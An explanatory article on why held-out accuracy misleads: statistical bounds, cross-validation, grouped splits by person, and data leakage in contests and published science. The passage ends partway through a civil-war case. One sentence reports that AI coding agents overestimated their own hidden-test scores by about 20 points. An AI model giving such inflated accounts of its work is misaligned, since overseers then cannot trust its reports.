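# Why validation accuracy is an unreliable measure of trust in a machine learning model

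## What does a validation score measure, and what does it leave open?

A validation score measures how well a machine learning model predicts on held-out data, which are labelled examples that its developers kept out of training to test it. The most common score is accuracy, the share of predictions that are correct. Developers use accuracy to compare models, researchers publish it as a headline result, and organisations give it heavy weight when deciding whether to deploy a model.

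A validation score uses a sample of data to estimate how often a model will be right in use, which nobody can observe beforehand. Statisticians can calculate quite precisely how far off such an estimate may be, provided that certain conditions hold. When they don't, a model can score 95% and still be useless. The test data may have contained a clue that is missing later, or the model may have learned an accidental pattern. The developers may also have tried so many models that one scored well by chance, or the model's own outputs may have shaped the data used to judge it.

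### Training, validation and test data

Suppose a developer builds a spam filter using *Spambase*, a 1999 data set distributed by the University of California, Irvine. It describes each of 4,601 e-mails by 57 numbers, which measure how often certain words and punctuation marks occur and how long the runs of capital letters are. Each e-mail is labeled spam or not spam, and about 39% are spam. The developer shuffles the e-mails and puts 2,601 into a training set, 1,000 into a validation set and 1,000 into a test set.

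The developer picks a simple method, K nearest neighbours. It classifies a new e-mail by finding the K most similar training e-mails and taking a majority vote of their labels. Seldin's textbook *Machine Learning* (2025) uses this method to show why accuracy on the training data does not test a model. With K = 1, the nearest neighbour of each training e-mail is that e-mail itself, so the filter gets all 2,601 right (unless two identical e-mails have different labels), however badly it does on new mail.

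The developer uses the validation set to choose K, trying many values on those 1,000 e-mails and keeping the one with the highest accuracy. That accuracy tends to be slightly too high, because the developer picked the K that happened to suit those particular e-mails. An unbiased estimate requires data that played no part in the choice, which is the purpose of the test set. But if the developer dislikes the test result, trains a neural network instead and keeps it because it does better on the test set, then the developer has used the test set for selection too. Seldin points out that the test score is then also biased.

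### What accuracy has to beat

Suppose the filter gets 930 of the 1,000 test e-mails right, or 93%. This is in line with the error of about 7% that UCI gives as typical for these data. Whether 93% is good depends on how well a classifier could do while ignoring the content of the e-mails. In a Carnegie Mellon University homework sheet on the same e-mails, students start by working out the error rate of a constant classifier, which gives the same answer whatever the input. The best constant answer is "not spam", which is right about 61% of the time, so a filter that scores 93% has learned something.

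When one class is rare, the comparison can come out very differently. Seldin gives the example of a fire alarm in a house worth 3,000,000 Danish kroner, where calling the fire brigade costs 2,000. If we assume that a fire breaks out on one day in 10,000, an alarm that never rings is right 99.99% of the time, but fire damage costs its owner an average of 300 kroner a day. An alarm that catches every fire but also rings on 1% of the days without one is only about 99% accurate, yet it costs about 20 kroner a day, a fifteenth as much. The right decision also depends on the value of the house. At an estimated fire risk of 0.05%, calling the brigade is worth the cost for a house worth 10,000,000 kroner but not for one worth 3,000,000.

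Spam filtering has a milder version of the same problem, since losing a good message is worse than seeing spam. According to UCI, a filter that never marks good mail as spam in these data lets 20 to 25% of the spam through. It misclassifies roughly 8 to 10% of all mail. Many people would still prefer it to the ordinary filter, which has a higher score.

Accuracy also depends on a cut-off. Most classifiers first produce a number, such as an estimated probability of spam, and flag the e-mail when the number is high enough. The AUC ("area under the curve") needs no cut-off. It is the probability that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Suppose two spam e-mails have scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three good ones have scores of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1. The spam e-mail has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs of one spam and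 one good e-mail, so the AUC is 0.83. With a cut-off of 0.5, the same filter classifies three of the five e-mails correctly. A filter that gives every e-mail the same low score and lets everything through also classifies three correctly, but its AUC is 0.5 because ties count as half. The AUC therefore reveals a model that has learned nothing, but it doesn't measure how harmful each kind of mistake is.

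### The guarantee for one fixed model

The figure of 93% could be off through bad luck alone. Once training is over, the filter no longer changes, so it has a fixed but unknown chance of error on a randomly drawn e-mail. Testing it on each e-mail is like tossing a biased coin once, and how closely we can estimate the bias depends on the number of tosses.

Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, answers it. For n independent values between 0 and 1, the probability that their average lies ε or more away from its expected value is at most 2e^(−2nε²). Setting this equal to a tolerated failure probability δ and solving for ε gives the guarantee that Seldin states for a single model: with probability at least 1 − δ, the measured accuracy lies within

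√( ln(2/δ) / (2n) )

of the true one. For n = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, ln(40) is about 3.69. Dividing by 2,000 gives 0.00184, whose square root is 0.043. The margin is 4.3 percentage points, and the filter's true accuracy should lie between 88.7% and 97.3%.

The formula does not depend on the model. It holds for a filter with one rule and for a neural network with billions of parameters, which is why held-out testing is so widely useful. The margin shrinks slowly, with the square root of n, so 100 test e-mails give a margin of 13.6 points, and getting down to one point takes about 18,400. The margin is also a worst-case figure. Gorriz (2026) notes in *When Is Accuracy Evidence?* that bounds of this type are needlessly wide when the errors vary little. For a filter that is right 93% of the time, the usual normal approximation gives a margin of about 1.6 points. Even so, up to one test set in twenty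 may give a score that is off by more than the stated margin, and nothing in the test set shows when this has happened.

Setting 2,000 e-mails aside leaves fewer to learn from, so many developers use cross-validation instead. They split the data into, say, ten parts ("folds"), train on nine, test on the tenth, repeat this until each part has been used for testing once, and average the ten results. Seldin calls the standard procedure a heuristic that is fairly robust in practice but has no theoretical guarantees.

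Ten-fold cross-validation tests ten models, but the developer usually trains an eleventh on all the data and uses that one. Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021), in *Cross-validation*, proved for ordinary linear regression that the result estimates the average error of models trained on many data sets of the same kind, rather than the error of the model at hand. The ten results also depend on one another, since any two of the training sets share eight of their nine parts. Error bars that ignore this dependence are too narrow. In their simulation with 90 examples and 1,000 input variables, intervals that should have missed the true error 10% of the time missed it 31% of the time. The intervals would have had to be about 1.6 times as wide to achieve the intended 10% rate.

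Ninety examples with a thousand variables is a hard case, but small samples with many measurements are common in brain imaging, the field Gorriz is concerned with. There, adding cross-validation folds does not necessarily add evidence, and one of the models may train on data with almost no patients from a rare subgroup.

### The conditions behind the guarantee

The margin of 4.3 points covers bad luck in the draw of e-mails and nothing else. To read the score as a forecast of how the filter will do in somebody's inbox, one needs four more things to be true:

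- The held-out data carry no illegitimate information about the answer. If the spam had reached the developer in files with "junk" in their names, and the file name had stayed among the inputs, the filter would score close to 100% and then lose its best clue on live mail. The term for this is data leakage.
- The held-out data resemble the data that the model meets in use. A difference between them is a distribution shift, and spam from 1999 is presumably a poor guide to the spam of 2026.
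- The held-out data did not guide the choice of model, whether that means the value of K, the method or the list of words to count.
- The model does not change the world that it predicts. Seldin gives the example of predicting congestion on a network link: once somebody reroutes traffic because of the prediction, the prediction is wrong. Spammers who reword their messages to get past a filter create a similar problem.

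The arithmetic also assumes that the examples are independent. If the 1,000 test e-mails were ten copies each of 100 different e-mails, they would provide no more information than those 100, and the correct margin would be 13.6 points.

Leakage and distribution shift do not invalidate the mathematics. The measured 93% is still close to the filter's true accuracy on mail like the tested mail, but that is no longer the mail people care about. Choosing a model by its test score is a more serious problem for the mathematics, which assumes that the filter was fixed before the test. In a feedback loop, a model's outputs change the data on which people later train or judge it, so a score that was correct on the day of the test may become incorrect because of the model itself.

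The *Spambase* dataset has a weakness of this sort. Its good mail came from the work and personal e-mail of the people who collected it, and UCI warns that the word "george" and the area code 650 are therefore signs of non-spam. On average, "george" makes up 1.27% of the words in the good mail and almost none in the spam. The word is sound evidence for a filter in George's own inbox but useless for one meant for the public. The test set cannot reveal this problem because its 1,000 e-mails came from the same mailboxes as the rest. Testing on another 10,000 e-mails from those mailboxes would make the accuracy estimate more precise, but it would still not measure how well the filter works for the public.

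*Toward a Taxonomy of Trust for Probabilistic Machine Learning* (Broderick, Gelman and colleagues, 2021) describes how trust in an analysis can break down when analysts translate a real-world goal into a goal for the data they have, turn that into a mathematical problem, choose an algorithm to solve it, or write the code. A held-out score is fairly good at detecting problems with the algorithm and the code, since a bad algorithm or a bug in training usually lowers accuracy. It is very weak at detecting problems in the step from the world to the data, because the held-out examples share whatever gaps the whole collection has. For example, the paper discusses seven trials of microcredit, small loans in developing countries. All seven recorded business profits, but only five recorded household consumption, and fewer still measured outcomes such as community health. Accurate predictions of profits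 would not show whether the borrowers' families lived better.

### Trust in a prediction and trust in a model

Validation accuracy measures how often a model's answers are correct, but not how the model reached them. Two spam filters can both score 93%, one by reading the sales language in spam and the other by looking for the name "George". *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), which introduced the explanation method LIME, describes a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on held-out data. The explanation of one of its predictions pointed to the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject.

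The same paper distinguishes two meanings of trust. A person may trust a prediction enough to act on it, or trust a model to behave reasonably once deployed. A validation score is evidence about the model, but it is much weaker evidence about any one prediction than people may suppose. Imagine that 900 of the 1,000 test e-mails are of familiar kinds and the filter gets 97% of them right, while the other 100 are first messages from strangers and it gets 57% right. Its overall accuracy is 93%, but someone waiting for an employer's first reply to a job application is relying on the 57%, which is not much better than a coin toss.

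Ribeiro and colleagues consider accuracy insufficient even for trust in the model, because real-world data often differ from the validation data and the metric may not match the model's purpose. For example, an article recommender can gain accuracy by recommending clickbait but lose readers as a result, so its owner might sensibly prefer a less accurate model.

In their review of related work, Ribeiro and colleagues describe three well-studied problems with relying on validation accuracy as "the primary measure of trust". They write that practitioners consistently overestimate their models' accuracy, propagate feedback loops, or miss data leaks. For overestimation they cite a 2008 study by Patel and colleagues of machine learning as a tool for software development. For feedback loops they cite a 2015 paper by Sculley and colleagues on "technical debt", the maintenance work that builds up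 in machine learning systems over time, and for leaks a 2011 paper by Kaufman, Rosset and Perlich on leakage in data mining. Leaks and feedback loops break conditions of the guarantee, whereas overestimation is an error of judgement that developers could make even with flawless test data.

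## How far do practitioners overestimate their own models?

Ribeiro and colleagues cite a small study as evidence that practitioners overestimate their models. In that study, *Examining Difficulties Software Developers Encounter in the Adoption of Statistical Machine Learning* (2008), Patel, Fogarty and colleagues interviewed researchers who had built applications with machine learning, then watched developers try to build one in a laboratory. Patel's doctoral dissertation at the University of Washington, *Lowering the Barrier to Applying Machine Learning* (2012), gives a fuller account and lists every participant's scores.

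### Ten students and 2,000 digits

The ten participants were graduate students who could program and had learned about machine learning in class, but had little practice applying it. Each had to build a program that reads handwritten digits for a simple pen-operated calculator. They drew example digits on a tablet, wrote code that turned each image into numbers, and picked a learning algorithm in Weka, a widely used toolkit that also runs the tests. The session took five hours, about four of them working time, according to the companion paper *Investigating Statistical Machine Learning As A Tool For Software Development* (2008). Halfway through, Patel handed out 200 more digits from four people, who had each written every digit five times. Participants knew that the final test would use other people's handwriting, and the maker of the best model won an extra $50 gift certificate.

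Patel then ran each finished model on 2,000 digits from 20 new people. The table lists the participants by the accuracy each had measured for their own model.

| Participant | Own test | 2,000 new digits | Gap (points) | Examples used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 98.0% | 75.3% | 22.7 | 200 |
| 4 | 95.6% | 82.9% | 12.7 | 250 |
| 10 | 93.4% | 84.4% | 9.0 | 500 |
| 9 | 92.8% | 78.8% | 14.0 | 320 |
| 5 | 91.3% | 84.7% | 6.6 | 425 |
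| 6 | 90.4% | 78.0% | 12.4 | 230 |
| 3 | 89.1% | 78.3% | 10.8 | 258 |
| 1 | 87.8% | 84.7% | 3.1 | 688 |
| 7 | 72.0% | 56.9% | 15.1 | 200 |
| 8 | 26.5% | 22.8% | 3.7 | 200 |
| Average | 83.7% | 72.7% | 11.0 | 327 |

Every participant overestimated their model's accuracy, by 11.0 percentage points on average. A paired t-test indicates that gaps this large would be very unlikely if the true average gap were zero (t(9) = 5.96, p < .001), and the 95% confidence interval for the average is roughly 7 to 15 points. Participant 2 measured 98.0% accuracy and stopped with time remaining, but the model got only 75.3% of the new digits right, misreading about one in four rather than one in fifty. Chance in a small test is unlikely to explain this 22.7-point gap, because Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of about 9.6 points for 200 independent test digits.

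The participants' own tests also ranked the models incorrectly. Participant 2 ranked first by self-measured accuracy but eighth on the new digits, while Participant 1 ranked eighth by self-measured accuracy but tied for first on the new digits. The ten tests used different collections of digits, so some mismatch between the two rankings is expected. Even so, the misranking is arguably worse than the 11-point overestimate, because if every score were 11 points too high, a developer choosing by score would still pick the best model.

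### The same handwriting on both sides

Patel attributes the gap to how participants split their data. They pooled the digits from the four writers, often with some of their own, and ran ten-fold cross-validation, in which Weka assigns examples to folds at random.

If a participant used only the 200 supplied digits, each fold holds 20 digits and the model trains on the other 180. Say one of the 20 is a four written by Ann. Ann wrote four other fours, and on average 3.6 of them are in the training data. The model can get the test digit right because it trained on Ann's other fours, whether or not it could read a stranger's. The same is true of nearly every digit in every fold, so the score measures how well the model reads digits from writers in its training data.

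The calculator needed a model that could read the handwriting of new people. Patel's correction is to leave one writer out of training. The model is trained on the 150 digits by three of the writers and tested on the 50 by the fourth. This is repeated for each writer, and the four results are averaged. None of Ann's fours can then help the model read Ann's test digits. This is the simplest form of a grouped split, which keeps all examples from one person, site or object on the same side of the split. Participants could also have trained on their own digits and tested on the supplied ones. None of the participants did either, though Participant 10 started to train on three writers and test on the fourth before going back to the random split because it was easier to do in Weka.

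Familiar handwriting probably doesn't account for all of the 11 points. Participants kept the features and algorithms that scored best, which biases a score upwards, as with the choice of K for the spam filter. Participant 2 also let an automatic procedure choose features by random cross-validation on all the data, and Patel thinks this probably increased the overestimate. Four or five writers are also a small sample of human handwriting. Patel did not retest the ten models with a split grouped by writer, so we don't know how many of the 11 points that would have removed.

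Participants with larger training sets tended to have smaller gaps. Participant 1 used 688 examples and was off by 3.1 points, while Participants 2 and 7 used only the 200 supplied digits and were off by 22.7 and 15.1 points. Patel found this relation significant (F(1, 7) = 14.00, p < .01) after leaving out Participant 8, whose model barely worked. The dissertation's explanation is that overfitting matters less when data are plentiful. That may be right, but participants chose how much data to collect, and those who collected more may have been more careful.

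### What the interviews add

The eleven researchers interviewed had each published several papers in leading venues, and some were machine learning specialists, but their experience did not prevent them from overestimating their models. One had built a model to recognise people's activities from sensor data. It scored 85% to 90% in cross-validation, but in use it "worked extremely well for some people and not well for others". After months of testing, the researcher found that a single person had supplied most of the training data. More varied data improved the results considerably, but the researcher had to redo the work on data, features and algorithm using a new test. Scoring the model separately on each person left out of training would probably have revealed the problem much earlier.

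Another interviewee trusted a classifier of online forum posts for several months. It used a table of features that a colleague had prepared, and it did well on the standard tests. The interviewee then read the posts, checked which features mattered most to the model, and found that it had learned to detect spam. Spam had flooded the forum during the event that the interviewee wanted to detect. When the spam features were removed, performance dropped. Keeping each author's posts together in either the training or the test set would probably not have exposed the problem without someone reading the posts, because the spam coincided with the event throughout the collection.

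### Overconfidence or a bad test?

The direction of the error seems fairly secure, because if each of the ten students had been as likely to underestimate as to overestimate their model, all ten would overestimate only about once in a thousand such studies. The size of the error is less certain. All ten models were tested on digits from the same 20 writers, so if those 20 happened to write badly, all ten gaps would be too large, and the t-test does not account for that. Patel also chose digits partly to see whether anyone would notice that random cross-validation misleads on this kind of data. The study is therefore a fair test of whether beginners notice the problem, but a poor guide to the average error in machine learning projects. The students also had only four hours, whereas professionals have months and colleagues to help them, although the interviews suggest that even this is not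 enough.

It is harder to say whether the students were overconfident, because Patel took their test scores as their estimates and the dissertation does not report how well they expected their models to do. Participant 2 evidently believed the 98.0%, or at least saw no reason to keep working. Participant 10 had thought of the better test but didn't use it. The study establishes that the participants' method was flawed, because they calculated their scores correctly but measured the wrong thing. Ribeiro and colleagues' phrase about consistent overestimation fits the numbers, but it suggests a psychological finding that nobody measured.

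The remedy depends on the cause of the overestimate. A warning against overconfidence might have persuaded Participant 2 to take a few points off the 98%, but it would not have revealed that Participant 1 had the better model, which a different split of the data might have done.

Later research on self-assessment only partly fills the gap. Yang, Suh and colleagues interviewed and surveyed people without formal training who build models for themselves, and reported several pitfalls they are prone to (*Grounding Interactive Machine Learning Tool Design in How Non-Experts Actually Build Models*, 2018). Such interviews can identify mistakes, but they cannot measure the difference between believed and true accuracy. *Misplaced Trust* (2020) compared people's ratings of their own machine learning expertise with their results on an 11-question test. Low scorers were spread almost evenly over the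 five levels from "no knowledge" to "expert", and more low scorers than medium or high scorers chose "expert". But these were participants in a decision-making experiment, and they rated themselves rather than a model they had built.

The size of the overestimate is clearer for AI coding agents than for human practitioners. In *AgentTime* (2026), two agents that had to predict their own scores on hidden tests guessed 20 points too high on average, although another model, Opus 5, usually guessed too low.

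### The same mistake in later research

The principle behind the grouped split is well established. Saeb, Lonini and colleagues (2017) argue in *The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning* that the validation set should differ from the training set in the same way as the data in clinical use will. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) turns this into a rule for splitting a table. If the model will have to deal with new identities, all rows that could reveal the same identity should be kept together. A personalised model of somebody's brain signals is a legitimate exception, and may train on that person's earlier recordings if its only job is to interpret their later ones.

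Researchers still overestimate their models. Varga (2026), in *On the Evaluation Protocol of "Gesture Recognition for UAV-Based Rescue Operation"*, examined a 2021 system by Liu and Szirányi that lets a drone recognise ten gestures by people in need of rescue, most of whom would not be in its training data. Liu and Szirányi reported more than 99% accuracy after randomly splitting data from six people into 90% for training and 10% for testing. If everyone contributed equally, holding out even one person would have put about 17% of the data in the test set, so Varga concludes that the same people must have been in both sets.

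Varga also points to the learning curves, in which test accuracy is slightly higher than training accuracy, and reports that three chatbots identified signs of leakage in them. This evidence is weaker because the prompt asked specifically about leakage and, according to one of the answers, some training techniques can temporarily produce this pattern. Varga did not retrain the system, so its accuracy on people it was not trained on remains unknown.

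Albzour (2026), in *A Leakage-Aware Comparative Benchmark of Machine Learning, Deep Learning, and Transformer Models*, compared random splits with splits by patient on 10,661 images of single blood cells, leukemic and normal, from 73 people. One type of model, built from many small decision trees, had an AUC of 0.920 when the images were split at random and 0.880 when each patient's images were kept together. A second type fell from 0.916 to 0.878. The collection comes with three folds that already keep each patient's images in a single fold, yet Albzour lists five published studies that split it by image instead, with accuracies of up to 97.9%.

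The grouped split's correction of 0.04 was too small. On 1,867 images from 28 further patients, the tree-based model reached only 0.744, so the grouped split had removed less than a quarter of the total overestimate of 0.18. The rest must have other causes, perhaps differences between the two groups of patients or chance variation in a sample of 28. A grouped split tests a model on new people from the same source, and a hospital's next patients may differ from them.

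The effect can be much larger than in the digit study or the leukemia images. Ifat, Mridul and Bhuiyan (2026), in *Patient-wise evaluation of sleep-disorder classifiers on the CAP Sleep Database*, rebuilt four published classifiers that look for sleep disorders in short segments of overnight recordings. They tested each one on the same 94 people, who were healthy or had one of four disorders. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the share of correct answers within each of the five groups, averaged over the groups, so guessing scores 0.2. The classifiers scored between 0.680 and 0.991 when segments were split at random between training and testing, but between 0.177 and 0.415 when no patient appeared in both. The lowest score is partly due to a flaw in how that classifier's code balances the groups, but the other three classifiers' scores also fell steeply.

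The sleep classifiers lost much more accuracy than the digit readers because they could predict the label by recognising the person. Each sleeper has one diagnosis, which labels every segment of the night, so a model that recognises the sleeper can predict the diagnosis. Every writer in Patel's study drew all ten digits, so familiarity with a writer's handwriting makes a four easier to read but gives no hint that the digit is a four. M. A. Little describes this mechanism in *Using and understanding cross-validation strategies. Perspectives on Saeb et al*, explaining that complex models can pick up a link between identity and diagnosis that a random split doesn't reveal.

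*Quantifying Methodological Inflation in Clinical Machine Learning* (Datta and Miranda Soberanis, 2026) reports results for 195 voice recordings from 32 people, 24 of whom had Parkinson's disease. The AUC was 0.892 when the recordings were split at random and 0.693 when no person's recordings were in both the training and test sets.

Some kinds of model gain more from the mistake than others. Ifat and colleagues also scored three models of their own on 30-second segments under both splits:

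| Model | Random split | Patients kept apart |
|---|---|---|
| Boosted decision trees | 0.877 | 0.450 |
| Neural network | 0.733 | 0.335 |
| Logistic regression | 0.491 | 0.392 |

The neural network easily beats logistic regression when the data are split at random, but loses when no patient appears in both the training and test sets. This is probably because flexible models can memorise more about each recording. Researchers who split at random will therefore tend to conclude that they need more complicated models, whether or not they do.

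*Lightweight Person-Place Relation Extraction from Historical Newspapers* (2026) describes a similar error, which the researchers caught in their own work. Their program decides whether a newspaper article connects a person with a place. They first split the person-place pairs at random. When they instead kept all pairs from the same document together, scores fell by 15 points for logistic regression and by up to 37 points for models made of decision trees. The corrected scores may still be somewhat too high, because the same people and places recur in different documents of the same newspaper.

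These examples don't show how common the mistake is. Varga singled out a paper whose results looked too good, and researchers mostly publish corrections when they have found an error. Ifat and colleagues come closest to a count, but only for one database. Of the 13 earlier studies they reviewed, four, published between 2021 and 2024, split recordings by segment, though for one of these the reviewers inferred the split from the published figures. Two others don't state whether patients were kept apart. Practice is better elsewhere. Varga notes that HaGRID, a collection of more than a million gesture images, comes already divided by person.

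Even researchers who know the rule can make mistakes. Many would repeat a grouped cross-validation several times, shuffling the data each time, to see how much the result varies. Datta and Miranda Soberanis found that this doesn't work with GroupKFold, the standard grouped splitter in the software library scikit-learn. It assigns people to folds by how many examples they have, and ten shuffles of the voice data all produced the same folds. A researcher who missed this would think that ten different splits had given the same result.

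The grouped split also shrinks the sample from the number of recordings to the number of people, which may help to explain why people avoid it. *Beyond Participant-Level Cross-Validation* (2026) cites a review of 65 studies that used smartphone data to track people's health or behaviour, in which the median number of participants was 52. If a model gives each of 52 people one diagnosis, Hoeffding's inequality puts the margin of error on its accuracy at about 19 points.

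With margins that wide, published accuracy can be too high even when every team splits its data correctly, because lucky results are the most likely to be published. In *Unraveling overoptimism and publication bias in ML-driven science*, Saidi, Dasarathy and Berisha (2024) note that published accuracy tends to fall as studies get larger, although a model with more data should do at least as well. They attribute this to a combination of overfitting and selective publication.

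## How does information about the answer leak into the data?

Splitting the data by person stops a model from getting a diagnosis right by recognising the patient. But information about the answer can also reach the model through a column filled in after the event, an ID number, or the gap left by deleting the answer. These are all forms of data leakage. The leak is usually in both the training and test data, so it raises the held-out score.

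The usual definition of leakage comes from *Leakage in data mining* (Kaufman, Rosset and Perlich, 2011) and its extended version, written with Stitelman (2012). The extended version defines leakage as the introduction of information about the target (whatever the model has to predict) that "should not be legitimately available". Practitioners already listed leakage among the top ten mistakes in data mining, but researchers had written little about it.

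### What makes information legitimate

Whether a model can legitimately use a piece of information depends on what the model is for and when it has to make its prediction. Rosset, Perlich and colleagues (2009), in *Medical Data Mining*, give the example of a model that predicts sickness from the number of working days people have missed. The pattern is real and will show up in any held-out sample, but the model is useless because people miss work after they fall ill, when the prediction is no longer needed.

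For predictions about the future, Rosset and colleagues turn this into a rule about time. The model predicts at time t, and the outcome is settled at t + Δt. Every input must have the value it had at time t, unaffected by the outcome or by any later change to the records. This rule is hard to follow because organisations keep updating their databases.

The same team broke the rule at IBM, where they predicted which companies would buy the firm's products. They used each company's dealings with IBM up to a fixed date, such as the end of 2006, to predict its purchases over the following year. Later they added text from the companies' websites, which they could download only in its current form. The word "Websphere", the name of an IBM product, predicted purchases of that product, most likely because companies mentioned it after buying it. The team deleted the obvious words by hand but thought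 subtler traces might remain.

Training examples can also reveal the test answers, so a rule about inputs is not enough. The 2012 paper therefore recommends careful data management followed by a "learn-predict separation". Suppose a hospital tests a model that predicts on 1 January which patients will catch pneumonia that month. The model's inputs must not include an antibiotic prescribed on 20 January, and its training data must not include records that reveal how those same patients fared, such as their February check-ups.

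A model can legitimately use information that doesn't cause the outcome. A barometer doesn't cause rain, but a forecaster can read it before the rain starts, so the reading is a fair input. Rosset and colleagues accept any association that is legitimately useful for prediction.

### Contests won through leaks

Some of the best-documented leaks come from data mining contests, because contestants gain by finding them and winners often publish their methods. Perlich, who had won several contests, said in a lecture that winning through a leak is easier than building a good model (summarised in mathbabe's *Columbia Data Science course, week 12*, 2012).

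In the KDD Cup 2008, Siemens asked contestants to find breast cancer in X-ray images. The training data covered 1,712 patients, 118 of whom had cancer, and described each suspicious spot by 117 numbers. Perlich, Melville and colleagues (2008), in *Breast Cancer Identification*, report that the patient's ID number also predicted cancer:

| Patient ID | Patients | Share with cancer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 20,000 | 254 | 36% |
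| 100,000 to 500,000 | 414 | 1% |
| 4,000,000 to 4,870,000 | 21 | 86% |
| Above 4,870,000 | 1,023 | 0% |

The same pattern held in the contest's test set. One of the two tasks was to list as many healthy patients as possible, and a single patient with cancer on the list disqualified the entry. Without the ID, the lists produced by the team's models typically included a patient with cancer within about the first 200 names. With the ID, they reached around 1,100 names before including one. The team submitted 1,020 names and won.

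The winners suspected that Siemens had merged data from different institutions, some of which treated cancer while others screened mostly healthy women. The organisers later explained that they had combined data from different time periods to get more cancer cases.

Deleting the ID would not have fixed this. Perlich and colleagues took only the harmless spots and tried to predict the patient's ID group from the 117 image measurements. They got an AUC of 0.865 for the lowest group and 0.75 for the highest. The images evidently carried traces of where or when they were taken, and a model could use those traces to infer the cancer rate. All contestants' scores were therefore probably too high, including those of teams that never looked at the ID.

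Rosset and colleagues argue that whether it was legitimate to use the ID depends on how patients came to be in each group. If a patient was in a group because she had cancer, as seems to have been the case here, the ID reveals the answer. If the groups were regions with different cancer rates, a model for use in those regions could fairly use those differences, though it would be better to give it the region directly.

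#### Traces of a deleted answer

In a 2008 contest run by INFORMS, a society for operations research, contestants had to find the hospital records of patients with pneumonia. The records listed up to four diagnosis codes, so the organisers deleted the pneumonia code to hide the answer. This left patients who had no other illness with no codes at all, so an otherwise normal record without a diagnosis was a sure sign of pneumonia.

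Rosset and colleagues, who won this contest too, estimate that the leak alone gave an AUC of 0.84, more than the runner-up's 0.83. Their own entry scored 0.88. They reached the same score without deliberately building the leak into the model, because their automatic feature-building software had apparently picked it up.

A small change to logistic regression, a standard method that adds up weighted inputs and turns the sum into a probability, had the same effect. The model had an AUC of 0.80 when the number of diagnosis codes was an ordinary numerical input, which meant the estimated risk could only rise or only fall as the number of codes increased. When the team treated each possible count as a separate category, the model could give "no codes" its own weight, and the AUC rose to 0.88. Someone who made this change without intending to exploit the leak would have seen it as an improvement.

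Perlich's lecture includes a similar case from an online shop that wanted to predict which customers buy jewellery. Whoever prepared the data kept only customers who had bought something, then removed the jewellery purchases. A customer whose spending in the data was zero must therefore have bought only jewellery. In another case, free shipping was an excellent predictor of big spending, but customers got free shipping because they had spent a lot.

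#### Prices from the future

Contestants in the 2010 INFORMS contest predicted whether a share price would be higher or lower in 60 minutes. According to KDnuggets' *Predicting stock price movements (over 60 minutes)* (2010), they had 609 variables, most of them recorded every five minutes, and submitted 147 entries. The organisers published an overall ranking and a separate ranking for entries "not using future information". None of the top three in the overall ranking appears in the top three of the other, which suggests that the leading entries used values from after the moment of prediction that a trader would not have had.

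Perlich also told her students about a stock market contest, unnamed in the lecture notes, where the winner had an AUC of 0.999. Share prices are close to random over short periods, so such a high score revealed the leak. A score of 0.88 for pneumonia looks much less suspicious.

#### Answers from outside the data

Leaked information can also come from outside the contest data. For the IJCNN 2011 Social Network Challenge, the organisers downloaded part of the friendship network of Flickr, a photo-sharing site, and replaced the users' names with random numbers. Contestants received about 7.2 million links between 1.1 million users. They had to estimate the probability that each of 8,960 further links, half of them invented, was real.

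In *Link Prediction by De-anonymization*, Narayanan, Shi and Rubinstein (2011) describe how they looked up many of the answers. They downloaded a larger part of Flickr and matched it to the contest network. They first identified ten very popular users by comparing how much the users' sets of followers overlapped in the two networks. An algorithm then matched more users, pairing two if enough of their already identified neighbours were the same. This identified both users in 64.7% of the test pairs, and 95.2% of those identifications were correct. For the other pairs, the team trained conventional prediction methods, partly on the answers they had looked up. They came first of 119 teams, with an AUC of 0.981.

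The team told the organisers what they were doing and offered to withdraw, but the organisers accepted the entry. Most of the high score came from reading a public website, so it is not evidence that anyone can predict friendships this well. The contest files did not break the time rule, because they did not contain the true answers. The answers leaked because they were available elsewhere, and benchmark answers can end up in a language model's training data in the same way.

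### Eight types of leakage

Narayanan later criticized leakage in scientific research. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, collected reviews of errors in many fields and sorted the leaks into eight types. The table's examples about blood pressure, tissue images and autism come from their article, and the others are new illustrations.

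| Type | Example |
|---|---|
| **Training and test data not cleanly separated** | |
| No test set | A developer reports a spam filter's accuracy on the e-mails it was trained on |
| Joint pre-processing | Someone copies examples of a rare disease to balance the classes and splits the data afterwards, so copies of one patient land on both sides |
| Joint feature selection | A developer picks the 20 words that best separate spam from good mail in all the data, then splits |
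| Duplicates | The same newsletter appears in both the training and the test set |
| **Illegitimate features** | |
| Feature that gives away the answer | A model predicts high blood pressure from the use of drugs against high blood pressure |
| **Test set does not match the claim** | |
| Temporal leakage | A filter meant for future spam trains on mail from 2026 and is tested on mail from 2025 |
| Dependence between training and test data | Tissue images from one patient are on both sides, though the claim is about new patients |
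| Sampling bias | A study of autism leaves out the borderline cases, which are the hardest to diagnose |

Joint feature selection leaks information about the test set even though the model never trains on it. With thousands of words to choose from, some will separate spam from good mail in these particular e-mails by chance. A developer who chooses words using all the data will favour those that also happen to work in the test set, so testing can no longer reveal that they only worked by chance.

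Kapoor and Narayanan do not divide illegitimate features into subtypes, because deciding what counts as illegitimate takes knowledge of the subject. A doctor sees at once what is wrong with using the blood pressure drugs as a feature, while a programmer may see only a column with a strong correlation.

They define leakage more broadly than Kaufman and colleagues do, as a spurious relationship between inputs and target that arises from how people collected, sampled or prepared the data. They acknowledge that earlier work did not treat sampling bias as leakage, but include it because it has the same cause, spurious correlation, and the same effect, an inflated score. The effect is the same, but the cause is less clear in the autism example, where no information about the answer reached the model and the test was too easy. One could equally call that example a distribution shift, because the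 tested population differed from the intended one.

The broad definition has the advantage of tying leakage to what researchers claim. Kapoor and Narayanan mention models that detect pneumonia in images from one hospital but do worse on images from another. A test at the first hospital is fair if the developers claim only that their model works there, but the test and its score are misleading if they claim that it detects pneumonia in general.

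### Predicting civil war

Most of the reviews that Kapoor and Narayanan collected point out errors without showing how correcting them changes the results. To find out, the two researchers reanalysed studies that predict civil war from facts about a country, such as its economic output, its poverty rate and whether it is a democracy. Political scientists had long used logistic regression, mainly to explain past wars. Several newer papers reported that complex models such as random forests, which combine many decision trees, predicted war far better, and some reported near-perfect results.

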